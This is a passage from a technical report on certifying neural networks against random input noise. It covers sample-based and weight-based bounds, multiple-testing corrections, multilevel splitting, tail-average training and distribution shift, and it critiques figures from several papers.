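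The ranking argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the predictions of any model. The argument also applies to the k-th smallest margin: the next margin falls below it with probability at most k/(N + 1). For a guarantee of 0.001 with 25,026 draws, one can report the 25th smallest margin, because 25/25,027 is just under 0.001. The nested guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ allowed only the seventh. But if the margin is continuous, the share of inputs below the 25th smallest margin exceeds 0.001 in about 47 per cent of tests.

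Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal because it averages over the test sample as well as the next input. The term is unrelated to safety margins. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a marginal guarantee to produce certificates against attackers with less computation. The standard method, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier on about 2,000 noisy copies of each image to prove that no small change can alter its prediction. The paper replaces this proof with a test that runs the classifier once, such as checking whether its top score exceeds a threshold.

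The quick test can approve an image whose prediction an attacker has changed. To limit how often this happens, Zargarbashi and colleagues tune the threshold on n calibration inputs. Without an attacker, the rule would be to choose the least strict threshold for which

(1 + number of false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next input as if it were a false approval, as in the ranking argument. One version of the method lowers the limit on the right-hand side to allow for an attacker. With a noise level of 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.14, it lowers a limit of 5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

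On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard method certified 70.06 per cent of images. The quick test approved 56.11 per cent, with α = 0.05 and a measured error rate of 2.29 per cent. Its certification step needed one run of the classifier instead of 1,950, although choosing the predicted label still took another 50. Applying the standard method to every image that the quick test rejected raised the share of approved images to 72.35 per cent, with an average of 779 runs for certification.

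Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate for a fixed calibration set can exceed α, and that the guarantee does not hold for each class or group of inputs. A company that calibrates thousands of separate systems once each may care mainly about the average error rate. But a hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for years depends on a single calibration set, and a bad set affects every patient. The nested guarantee suits the hospital better because it limits the probability of drawing such a set.

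A nested guarantee always implies a marginal one. The next margin can fall below r̂ because the certificate is false, which has probability at most δ, or it can fall below r̂ even though the certificate is true, which has probability at most ε. The probability that it falls below r̂ is therefore at most ε + δ, or 0.00101 for the usual values. When r̂ is the smallest of 11,508 margins, the ranking argument gives a much tighter bound of 1/11,509, about 0.00009.

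### Independent draws from the right distribution

The bound (1 − ε)^N holds only if the samples are independent. Suppose an engineer records 11,508 noisy images of an unchanging scene, but the camera's noise changes only once every ten images. The recording then contains about 1,151 independent draws, and 0.999¹¹⁵¹ is about 0.32, so the confidence is about 68 per cent instead of 99.999 per cent. The engineer cannot detect this from the smallest margin alone and has to know how the images were recorded.

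The ranking argument requires only that every ordering of the N + 1 inputs is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. For example, if all the images in one session share the same unknown smear on the lens, the 1/(N + 1) limit still holds for the next image from that session. But the test covers only one smear, so the nested guarantee fails for images from other sessions.

The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use, or the certificate will not apply to that use. Anderson and Sojoudi note that requiring independent and identically distributed samples rules out selecting more informative inputs to save effort. Rare-event methods favour such inputs, but they must correct for the selection.

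### Repeated tests

The calculation of δ applies to one test of one network at one noise radius. Engineers often want to know the largest radius at which a network is safe, and a natural way to find it is bisection. This method tests the radius in the middle of a range, then repeats the process on the upper half if the network passes and on the lower half if it doesn't. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* includes such a search, which draws new samples at every step but states a single δ for the result.

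The δ for a single test is too small to bound the error probability of the whole search. Each step is another chance to certify an unsafe radius by luck, and one wrong pass sends the search on to larger radii. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of J tests goes wrong is at most Jδ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ten steps lower the guaranteed confidence from 0.99999 to 0.9999. With δ = 0.05, they lower it from 0.95 to 0.5.

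Splitting δ equally among the steps restores the guarantee. For ten steps and an overall δ of 10⁻⁵, each step needs 13,809 draws instead of 11,508. The increase is small because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The engineer can avoid the correction by writing down a list of radii in advance, testing them from the smallest upwards and stopping at the first failure. This search certifies an unsafe radius only if the network passes the test at the smallest unsafe radius on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The confidence doesn't depend on the length of the list, but a fine grid may take a hundred tests where bisection takes seven.

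Zargarbashi and colleagues face the same problem in a version of their method that estimates a separate error probability for each of n calibration inputs. They compute a Clopper–Pearson bound with confidence 1 − δ/n for each input, so that all n bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. They then subtract δ from the permitted error rate α, so the final guarantee has a single probability.

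Retesting a failed network with new samples makes a false certificate more likely. At ε = 0.01 with 299 draws, a network with failure probability 0.011 passes a single test with probability 0.037. If an engineer allows up to twenty attempts, it passes at least once with probability 0.53. The same problem is harder to notice when a team trains fifty networks, tests them all and deploys one that passed. The certificate would be sound if the team had planned the fifty tests and divided δ by fifty.

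Adding samples after a failed test also counts as a second test. Suppose the engineer draws 11,508 inputs, finds one failure, draws more until there are 14,231, and then reports the second smallest margin. Each test has δ = 10⁻⁵ on its own, but the combined procedure guarantees only δ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

An engineer who reports the smallest margin can choose the tolerance ε after seeing the test results. For a given N and δ, the smallest margin is a valid bound at every tolerance from 1 − δ^(1/N) upwards. If the statement is true at the strictest of these tolerances, it is true at all the others, because the level never falls as ε rises. After 11,508 draws, for example, the engineer can look at the margins before deciding between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. Choosing k after seeing the margins requires a correction to δ. With 25,026 draws, the smallest margin is valid at a tolerance of 0.00046 and the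 seventh smallest at 0.00097, each with confidence 0.99999. An engineer who looks at all seven smallest margins and reports the most favorable pair of margin and tolerance has to divide δ by seven.

Changing the network in response to the test weakens the guarantee most. If the engineer retrains it on the failed samples until all 11,508 margins are positive, the network depends on the test inputs. A sufficiently flexible network could learn to handle exactly those inputs and remain as unsafe as before on the rest. The union bound doesn't help, because retraining could have produced any of an enormous number of networks. The retrained network must be tested on a fresh sample, and the δ values for this test and the one the original network failed must add up to no more than the total δ allowed.

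## Bounds computed from the network's weights, and very small tolerances

A sampled certificate always has a confidence below 1, because the test inputs might be unrepresentative. Weng and colleagues avoid this with PROVEN, which computes the bound from the network's weights. It uses no test sample, so the bound holds with certainty and needs no δ. However, PROVEN works only for particular noise distributions, and its bound is often far below the true level for deep networks or strong noise.

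### Enclosing the margin between two linear functions

PROVEN builds on tools for adversarial inputs. Suppose the noise changes each coordinate of a clean input x̄ by at most R, the noise radius. Worst-case tools such as Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert compute two linear functions L and U such that

L(x) ≤ margin at x ≤ U(x)

for every input x within the radius. The network itself doesn't have to be linear.

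The tools build L and U from bounds on single neurons. If a ReLU neuron's incoming value z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output, max(0, z), is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and never below the line cz, for any slope c from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, while CROWN can give them different slopes. The tools then substitute these lines into the network, layer by layer. To construct L, they use the lower line where the next step multiplies the neuron's output by a positive weight, and the upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the input.

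If L(X) is at least r, then so is the margin. The ε-quantile of L(X) is therefore a lower bound on r̄(ε), and by the same argument the ε-quantile of U(X) is an upper bound. If the upper bound is negative, the network does not meet the tolerance ε.

The one-neuron network from the first section shows how much the enclosure can lose. Its neuron receives z = x − 0.99, which ranges from −0.99 to 0.01, so the upper line has the height 0.01x. The margin is 1 minus 10,000 times the neuron's output, which gives

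L(x) = 1 − 100x.

For X uniform on [0, 1], L(X) is uniform between −99 and 1, and its ε-quantile is −99 + 100ε. At ε = 0.01 the lower bound is −98, while the true level is 1. The corresponding bound on the failure probability is 0.99, a hundred times the true value of 0.0099. The straight line matches the neuron at both ends of the interval, but its slope is constant, whereas the neuron is flat over most of the interval and steep over the short remainder.

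### From the linear function to a probability

The remaining step is to find the distribution of L(X) = wᵀX + d, a weighted sum of the noisy inputs. If the inputs are independent and there are few of them, one can combine their densities by convolution and get the distribution exactly. For images, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. They assume that the pixels vary independently, stay within R of their clean values, and have distributions symmetric around those values. Write μ = L(x̄) for the value of L at the clean image and ‖w‖ for the length of the weight vector. Then

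P(L(X) ≤ r) ≤ exp(−(μ − r)² / (2R²‖w‖²)) for r ≤ μ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for r gives the certified lower bound

r̂ = μ − R‖w‖ √(2 ln(1/ε)).

Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent, bounded inputs with the right means, so symmetry isn't essential. Independence matters more, because correlated pixels can all lower the margin together.

A worst-case analysis of the same linear function subtracts R times the sum of the absolute weights. If all 784 pixels have the same absolute weight |w|, that is 784R|w|, whereas Hoeffding's inequality at ε = 0.0001 subtracts only about 120R|w|. The worst-case amount is larger because an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction, while random noise on different pixels mostly cancels.

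Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution within the given range, so it is loose for uniform noise. Under uniform noise, L(X) is roughly normal with standard deviation R‖w‖/√3, provided a few pixels don't dominate the sum. Its 0.001-quantile is then about 1.8R‖w‖ below μ, while the inequality guarantees only that it is at most 3.7R‖w‖ below.

Weng and colleagues also treat normal noise, which can be correlated. L(X) is then exactly normal, but the bound on the margin is only approximate, because the noise can leave the region in which L is a valid lower bound. They limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius so that 99.7 per cent of the noise stays inside, but that figure is for a single pixel. If 784 pixels vary independently at this limit, the probability that all of them stay inside is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12 per cent, which is too low for a guarantee of 99.99 per cent.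 To keep the probability of leaving the region below 0.0001, the radius would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations, and one would have to add this probability to the tolerance.

### Why the gain shrinks with depth

Weng and colleagues compared the largest noise radius that PROVEN could certify with the radius certified by a worst-case tool. They call the required probability a "confidence", but it is 1 − ε in this report's terms, since no test sample is involved. The table gives their averages over ten images for ReLU networks, with CROWN as the worst-case tool.

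| Network (layers × neurons) | Worst-case radius | PROVEN, ε = 0.0001 | PROVEN, ε = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 0.0360 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

Accepting a failure probability of one in 10,000 increases the certified radius by 76 per cent for the shallowest network and by 11 per cent for the deepest. With independent, bounded noise, as in the table, the largest gain was a factor of 3.5, for a small convolutional network with arctan neurons. The reported gains with normal noise reach a factor of 7, but they rely on the approximate bound. For a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, the gain was below 2 per cent.

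In the last column, a tolerance of 0.95 guarantees only a 0.05 probability of a safe output, which is useless in practice, yet the certified radius is hardly larger than at 0.0001. The linear bounds, rather than the probability step, therefore limit the radius. They have to enclose the margin at every input within the radius, including inputs that almost never occur, and the enclosure loosens quickly as the radius grows. Each layer also starts from the intervals computed for the previous layer, so the looseness builds up with depth.

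A tighter enclosure helps PROVEN certify a larger radius. On an MNIST network with three layers of twenty neurons, PROVEN increased the certified radius by 27 per cent with Fast-Lin and by 71 per cent with CROWN, whose enclosure is tighter.

### The 2022 comparison with sampling

In the MNIST experiments described earlier, Anderson and Sojoudi compared PROVEN with the smallest sampled margin on networks that Weng and colleagues had released. The table shows the bounds at ε = 0.001 for the smallest and largest of the four ReLU networks, averaged over ten images with one random rival class each. The sampled bounds have a confidence of 0.99999.

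| Noise radius | 2 × 20, PROVEN | 2 × 20, sampled | 3 × 1,024, PROVEN | 3 × 1,024, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 | −6872.3 | 6.89 |

At radius 0.1, sampling certifies the small network on average, while PROVEN fails by a wide margin. A worst-case method would usually fail too, because the smallest unsafe radius averages about 0.07. In this setting, PROVEN took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop and the 25,026 draws took 0.6 seconds.

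The published figures also show where PROVEN's bounds become loose. For the small network at radius 0.1, the bounds are −42.09, −39.43 and −38.61 at tolerances of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. The Hoeffding formula reproduces all three if μ averages −35.8 and R‖w‖ averages 1.70, so the probability step at ε = 0.001 lowers the bound by only 6.3 units. The rest of the looseness comes from the enclosure, whose lower bound on the margin at the clean images averages −35.8. The actual margin there can't be negative, because the network gives the "true" class its highest score on each clean image.

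Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that PROVEN gives the tighter bound for small radii. The first row of the table doesn't support this, because the two methods can't have measured the same margins. At radius 0.01, the formula fits the small network's figures with μ = 25.2 and R‖w‖ = 0.18. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the absolute weights add up to at most √784 = 28 times ‖w‖. No input within the radius can then lower L by more than 28 × 0.18, or about 5. If the enclosure is valid, the worst-case margins average at least 20. But the smallest sampled margins average 14.11, and each belongs to an actual input within the radius. An unlucky sample can't explain the difference, because L is a lower bound for every input within the radius.

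A general difference in scale is unlikely to explain the gap. The sampled bound is the minimum of the margins, without any rescaling, and the two methods agreed closely on 100 randomly generated linear classifiers at radius 0.01, with averages of 1.96 for PROVEN and 1.97 for sampling. Different images, rival classes or preprocessing could account for the gap on the trained networks. Anderson and Sojoudi describe the images and rivals as random but don't state that both methods used the same draws. The gap has the same direction on all four MNIST ReLU networks and on a CIFAR-10 network. Separate random draws for each network would rarely produce this pattern, though a single draw reused for every network could. Since the cause can't be determined from the published description, the small-radius rows are no evidence about which bound is tighter. The result at radius 0.1 is less sensitive to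 such a discrepancy, since halving or doubling −42.09 would still leave it far below zero.

The results for the linear classifiers also confirm that the enclosure is the main problem. The enclosure is exact for a linear network, and PROVEN stayed close to sampling even at radius 1, where PROVEN gave −4.13 and sampling gave −2.60.

### Dividing the input region

Branch and bound tightens the enclosure and still gives an outright guarantee. It divides the input region into pieces and computes new linear functions on each. Every input in a piece is safe if the lower function is nonnegative throughout the piece, and unsafe if the upper function is negative throughout it. The procedure then divides the undecided pieces further. At any stage, the total probability of the unsafe pieces is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives an upper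 bound.

On the one-neuron network, the first halving proves that all inputs up to 0.5 are safe, because the neuron is inactive there. Halving the undecided piece six times in total limits the failure probability to at most 0.0156. The seventh halving produces a piece on which every output is unsafe, so the failure probability is between 0.0078 and 0.0156. After fourteen halvings it is between 0.00989 and 0.00995, which certifies the network at ε = 0.01. The single enclosure of the whole interval gave a limit of 0.99.

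A ReLU network's inputs can also be divided more efficiently, by which neurons they activate. The network is linear on each resulting set, so L and U equal the margin there. For the one-neuron network, a single cut at 0.99 gives the exact distribution of the margin. In general, the exact failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the unsafe parts of all these sets. A network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns of active neurons, although many of them never occur.

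Computing the probability of each piece can also be hard. The sets on which a ReLU network is linear have slanted faces, which makes their probabilities hard to compute in high dimensions. Boxes are easier, because with independent inputs the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. But the number of boxes grows quickly. Halving each of six inputs once gives 64 boxes, whereas halving each of 784 pixels once gives about 10²³⁶. A practical algorithm therefore has to choose which pieces to divide and in which direction.

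Computing the failure probability exactly is at least as hard as worst-case verification, because for a continuous network the probability is zero if and only if no input in the support has a negative margin. Weng and colleagues note that finding the smallest harmful change to an input of a ReLU network is NP-complete. But an engineer doesn't need an exact value. Branch and bound can stop as soon as its upper limit on the failure probability falls below the tolerance, and the upper and lower curves of Kofnov and colleagues are valid even before they converge.

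### Language-model certificates from means and variances

Networks with billions of weights are far beyond such divisions. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, use concentration inequalities instead, which limit how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality is the simplest. If the margin has mean m and standard deviation s, the probability that it falls to m − t or below is at most s²/t², which gives

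r̂ = m − s/√ε.

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and standard deviation of the margin. At ε = 0.1, it subtracts 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, whereas a normally distributed margin would require subtracting only 1.3. The figures are 32 and 3.1 at ε = 0.001, and 1,000 and 4.8 at one in a million. The inequality is therefore of little use for very small tolerances.

In their basic model, Zhou and colleagues add independent, bounded noise to the numbers that enter some part of the network, and they extend the theory to noise that is neither independent nor bounded. They point out that the mean under noise may differ from the value for the clean prompt. Let C be the largest such shift over m prompts, and V the largest variance. With probability at least 1 − φ, an internal value then changes by less than

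C + √(Vm/φ)

on all m prompts at once. The factor m is the price of covering every prompt. For 70 prompts and φ = 0.05, numbers that they use in one experiment, the second term is about 37 standard deviations. A version based on a Hoeffding-type inequality replaces this term with one that grows only with the logarithm of m/φ. It requires a limit on how strongly the network can magnify a change in its input, and some parts of a language model may have no such limit.

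They certify a single prompt if the margin of the correct answer exceeds the expected shift plus a concentration term. The model then answers correctly on all but a share φ of the perturbed versions of that prompt, where φ is a tolerance they set at 0.1. The necessary mean and variance can be estimated from a small set of perturbed prompts, but the certificate is then only as reliable as those estimates.

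They tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on classification tasks in which the first generated token is the answer. Some perturbations changed the layout of the prompt, while others added typing errors, invisible characters or markup. They kept only tasks on which the model reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of at least 70 per cent on clean prompts and lost more than 1 per cent under perturbation. The table shows the average percentage of prompts certified, before and after correcting the model's scores by subtracting the predictable part of the shift.

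| Model and perturbation | Chebyshev, before | Chebyshev, after | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layout | 7.9 | 17.4 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Olmo, layout | 8.9 | 36.4 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen, layout | 9.4 | 55.7 | 0 | 27.4 |
| Llama, text | 20.7 | 29.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Olmo, text | 8.8 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, text | 32.4 | 63.8 | 12.4 | 31.0 |

Before the correction, most prompts had no certificate, even with a tolerance as large as 10 per cent. On the prompts that had one, the models answered the perturbed versions with a balanced accuracy of nearly 100 per cent, well above the certified 90. As with PROVEN, a missing certificate often reflects a loose bound rather than a fragile model. The correction changes the model as well as the certificate, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean prompts somewhat.

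### What sampling costs at small tolerances

Sampling avoids the looseness of these inequalities, but the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε. No method that uses only independent random inputs and their margins can avoid this growth. Suppose a rule always certifies some perfectly safe network after N draws. If that network is changed so that it fails on a set of inputs with total probability just above ε, all N draws miss the set with probability about (1 − ε)^N. The rule then has the same data as before and wrongly certifies the changed network. To keep the probability of this error at or below δ, the rule needs roughly ln(1/δ)/ε draws.

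With δ = 10⁻⁵, certifying a tolerance of one in a million takes about 11.5 million draws, and one in a billion takes 11.5 billion. In 2018, Webb and colleagues reported run times for networks of different sizes. They could draw ten billion samples in about three minutes for a tiny network with six inputs. For an image classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, five billion took around twenty minutes. For a DenseNet, an image classifier with about two million weights, five million took about an hour. At these speeds, certifying a tolerance of one in a billion would take three and a half minutes for the tiny network, 46 minutes for the smaller image classifier and 96 days for the DenseNet.

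Linear bounds can reduce the time each draw takes. Anderson and Sojoudi keep the first layers of a network and replace the later ones with a linear lower bound on the margin. The margins of this shallower network never exceed the true ones, so the smallest sampled margin is still a valid bound with the same confidence. In tests on random networks with 3 to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 when they kept only a few layers. They describe the loss in the bound as minimal. However, the number of draws stays the same, so the speedup doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

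### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce the number of draws by no longer requiring them to be independent samples from P. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. They count ties as failures, so the target is P(Z ≤ 0). For falling thresholds z₁ > z₂ > … > z_K = 0,

P(Z ≤ 0) = P(Z ≤ z₁) · P(Z ≤ z₂ | Z ≤ z₁) · … · P(Z ≤ 0 | Z ≤ z_(K−1)).

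A probability of 10⁻¹², for example, is the product of twelve factors of 0.1, and each of these is easy to estimate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from P and compute their margins.
2. Set the threshold so that a fixed share of the inputs, usually the lowest 10 per cent, have margins at or below it. If this threshold would be negative, use zero.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the remaining ones at random until there are N again.
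4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, and reject any step that would raise its margin above the threshold. When P isn't uniform, the chance of accepting a step also depends on how likely the new input is.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the observed shares.

The random steps spread the copies out again, ideally making them fresh samples from the inputs below the current threshold. If no input is unsafe, the threshold never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero.

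After k rounds at 10 per cent, the threshold also estimates the level at ε = 10⁻ᵏ, so one run gives rough estimates of the level at tolerances of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per round, estimating a failure probability p of 10⁻¹² by splitting takes about 120 million runs of the network. If the samples in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁴ draws for the same accuracy. The number of runs needed for splitting grows with the number of factors, and so with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p.

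Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that unsafe inputs exist for 172 of the network's 500 safety properties. Splitting found unsafe inputs for all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On the DenseNet, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour, and the two estimates agreed wherever plain sampling was feasible.

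An unsafe input found during the run proves that the network can fail, but the estimated probability is not a proven bound. The estimate is unbiased if the random steps produce perfect samples at every round and the margin has a continuous distribution, but a finite number of steps leaves the copies dependent on their starting points. Even an unbiased estimate can be too low in a particular run, and the method gives no δ that bounds how often this happens.

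Continuity can fail for ReLU networks. The one-neuron network has a margin of exactly 1 on 99 per cent of its inputs, so the lowest 10 per cent of the samples includes inputs with margin 1, and the first threshold is 1. Every input is at or below this threshold, so the algorithm discards nothing and the next round starts from the same distribution. The observed share is 1, so the running product stays at 1, the stopping rule doesn't apply, and the algorithm practically never finishes. Keeping only the lowest 0.5 per cent would solve the problem here, but an engineer would have to know about the region where the margin is constant.

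The method can also miss failures that lie far from other low-margin inputs. Suppose a network has a broad region where the margin falls as low as 0.1, and a distant pocket of probability 10⁻⁶ where it drops abruptly from 1 to −1. With 10,000 initial draws, 99 per cent of runs miss the pocket in the first round. The copies then gather in the broad region, and their small steps can't cross the safe inputs in between, so the algorithm returns zero. Webb and colleagues repeated their estimates 30 times and found very little variation. In this example, all 30 runs would miss the pocket at the start with probability 0.74, so close agreement between runs doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

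## What the certificate leaves open: severity, changed inputs and attackers

A valid certificate limits how often outputs are unsafe when inputs are drawn from one distribution, but not how bad the unsafe outputs are. It may no longer hold if that distribution changes or an attacker chooses the inputs.

### How bad the rare failures are

Suppose two networks each have a margin of 3 with probability 0.96. In the remaining 4 per cent of cases, the first has a margin of −0.1 and the second has a margin of −100. At a tolerance of 0.05, both have the level 3, and both fail with probability 0.04. If the networks control a vehicle's brakes and the margin is in metres, the vehicle sometimes stops ten centimetres too far with the first network and a hundred metres too far with the second.

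The level can't distinguish the two because, like value at risk, it depends on a single point of the distribution. The tail average also takes the levels at all stricter tolerances into account:

T(ε) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε r̄(u) du.

This is the mean margin over the worst ε share of probability. At ε = 0.05, that share consists of the 4 per cent of failures and another 1 per cent with margin 3. The tail averages are therefore

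- mild network: (0.04 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 3)/0.05 = 0.52,
- severe network: (0.04 × (−100) + 0.01 × 3)/0.05 = −79.4.

The level never falls as the tolerance rises, so r̄(u) ≤ r̄(ε) for every u up to ε, and hence the tail average T(ε) is at most r̄(ε). If the tail average is nonnegative, so is the level. The converse fails because the severe network has a nonnegative level but a negative tail average.

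Some texts define the tail average as the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for the total reward that a learning agent collects. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions, but they can differ widely when single values have positive probability. Both example networks have a level of 3 and their margins never exceed it, so the alternative definition averages over all outcomes. It gives 2.876 and −1.12 instead of 0.52 and −79.4.

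Failures can be severe even when the tail average is nonnegative. If a network has margin −100 with probability 0.01 and margin 30 otherwise, its tail average at ε = 0.05 is 4, because the margins of 30 within the worst 5 per cent outweigh the margins of −100. An engineer who cares only about the severity of failures can average the shortfall max(0, −Z), which is zero for every safe output. The mean shortfall is 0.004 for the mild network, 4 for the severe one and 1 for this one.

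Sampling alone can't certify a tail average, because the average depends on how low the unsampled margins go. The smallest sampled margin is a valid bound on the level whatever those margins are. Lowering a network's margin to −10⁸ on a set of inputs with probability one in a million reduces the tail average at ε = 0.05 by about 2,000, yet 11,508 draws miss the set with probability 0.99. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) similarly finds intrinsic limits to learning from tail averages when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

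Certification becomes possible if the margin has a known floor m, from a physical limit or from a worst-case tool such as CROWN. Suppose that testing has also certified a lower bound r̂ on the level at a tolerance η below ε, with r̂ ≥ m. The level is then at least m at tolerances below η and at least r̂ from η upwards, so

T(ε) ≥ (η/ε)m + (1 − η/ε)r̂.

With m = −100, r̂ = 3, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the tail average is at least 0.94. A loose floor is good enough here because its weight is only 2 per cent.

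### Training for the tail average

Robey and colleagues use the tail average to train networks that are robust to most random perturbations. For each training image, they want to minimise a high quantile of the loss, the value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ε of the noise. This quantile is hard to optimise because it is neither convex nor smooth, so they instead minimise the tail average, which is the mean loss over the worst ε share of the noise. The tail average is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, so a low tail average guarantees a low quantile.

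The tail average of a loss ℓ is also the smallest value of

α + E[max(0, ℓ − α)]/ε

over all numbers α. The training algorithm uses this formula as follows:

1. Draw several random perturbations of each training image and compute their losses.
2. Raise α if more than a share ε of these losses reach it, and lower α if fewer do. Repeat this with fresh perturbations for a fixed number of steps.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed α.

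Perturbations with losses below α do not affect the weights. With ε = 1, the method trains on the average loss, and as ε shrinks, it approaches training on the worst loss.

Trained on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of radius 8/255, the new method's network classified 93.82 per cent of clean images correctly. Ordinary training reached 94.38 per cent, and standard adversarial training, which uses perturbations found by an attack algorithm, reached 84.38 per cent. For 88.55 per cent of images, the new network was correct on at least 99 per cent of the noise, compared with 82.90 per cent of images for the best alternative. Robey and colleagues describe this lead as more than six percentage points, but the figures in their table differ by 5.65. The lead was 1.8 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.2 points on MNIST. Under attack, the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10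 fell to 0.71 per cent, compared with 47.07 per cent after standard adversarial training.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the method as a compromise between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which is robust but overly cautious. The thesis repeats the method's results unchanged but omits the 2022 paper's claim that, for symmetric noise, a tolerance of one half amounts to training on the average loss. That claim is wrong in general, because symmetric noise can produce a skewed loss whose median differs from its mean.

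*PRBench* ranks the methods differently. In its CIFAR-10 tests, 98.01 per cent of images were robust to 99 per cent of the noise after standard adversarial training, compared with 92.56 per cent after tail-average training. Both figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Robey and colleagues count all images, which *PRBench* treats as a possible inconsistency in their code.

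Most of the disagreement comes from this choice. Dividing each robust share in Robey and colleagues' table by the accuracy on clean images puts adversarial training ahead there too, with 97.6 against 94.4 per cent. Multiplying the shares in *PRBench* by the clean accuracy gives approximate shares of all images, which the fourth column of the table shows. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Robust to 99% of noise, among correctly classified images | Robust to 99% of noise, among all images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
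|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.00 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.02 |
| Tail average | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, standard | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 49.18 |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD variant | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 47.06 |

Among all images, training on noisy copies does best, and tail-average training does slightly worse than ordinary training. The count over all images is the relevant one for a user who needs correct answers. The tail-average network in *PRBench* is almost four points less accurate on clean images than the one in the 2022 paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of its poor result. Robey and colleagues say their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* it took 61 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for standard adversarial training.

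### When the inputs change

Suppose a network has a certificate for the input distribution P, but its inputs in service have another distribution Q. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. An unsafe output is one such event, so its probability under Q is at most

ε + d.

If no event is more than κ times as likely under Q as under P, the failure probability under Q is also at most κε. The same reasoning applies to the event that the margin falls below r̄(ε), so the level under Q is at least r̄(ε) at tolerance ε + d and also at tolerance κε.

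At strict tolerances, even a small distance d can make up most of the bound. With ε = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the bound on the failure probability is 0.011, eleven times the tolerance. If one image in a hundred now shows fog, which never occurred before, and the classifier misclassifies every foggy image, the failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01099, close to the bound. The bound κε doesn't apply in this case, because foggy images had probability zero under P and so no finite κ exists. It is more useful when familiar conditions only become more common. If night-time images double in frequency and nothing else becomes more than twice as likely, the failure probability is at most 0.002.

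Both bounds can become useless for images. Suppose the noise on 784 pixels is independent and uniform within a radius of 0.1, and the radius grows by 1 per cent to 0.101. Only about 0.04 per cent of the new noise patterns have every pixel within the old range, so d is 0.9996. If the radius instead shrinks from 0.101 to 0.1, the probability of the patterns that remain possible rises by a factor of 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400. At ε = 0.001, the bound κε is then above 1, even though the noise is weaker. The bounds are this loose because they must hold for every network, including one that fails exactly on the patterns that gained probability.

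The margin gives a better bound when the change shifts every input only slightly. Multiplying each old noise pattern by 1.01 produces the wider noise and moves no pixel by more than 0.001. If a change of this size lowers the margin by at most e, the certificate stays valid as long as the level is at least e.

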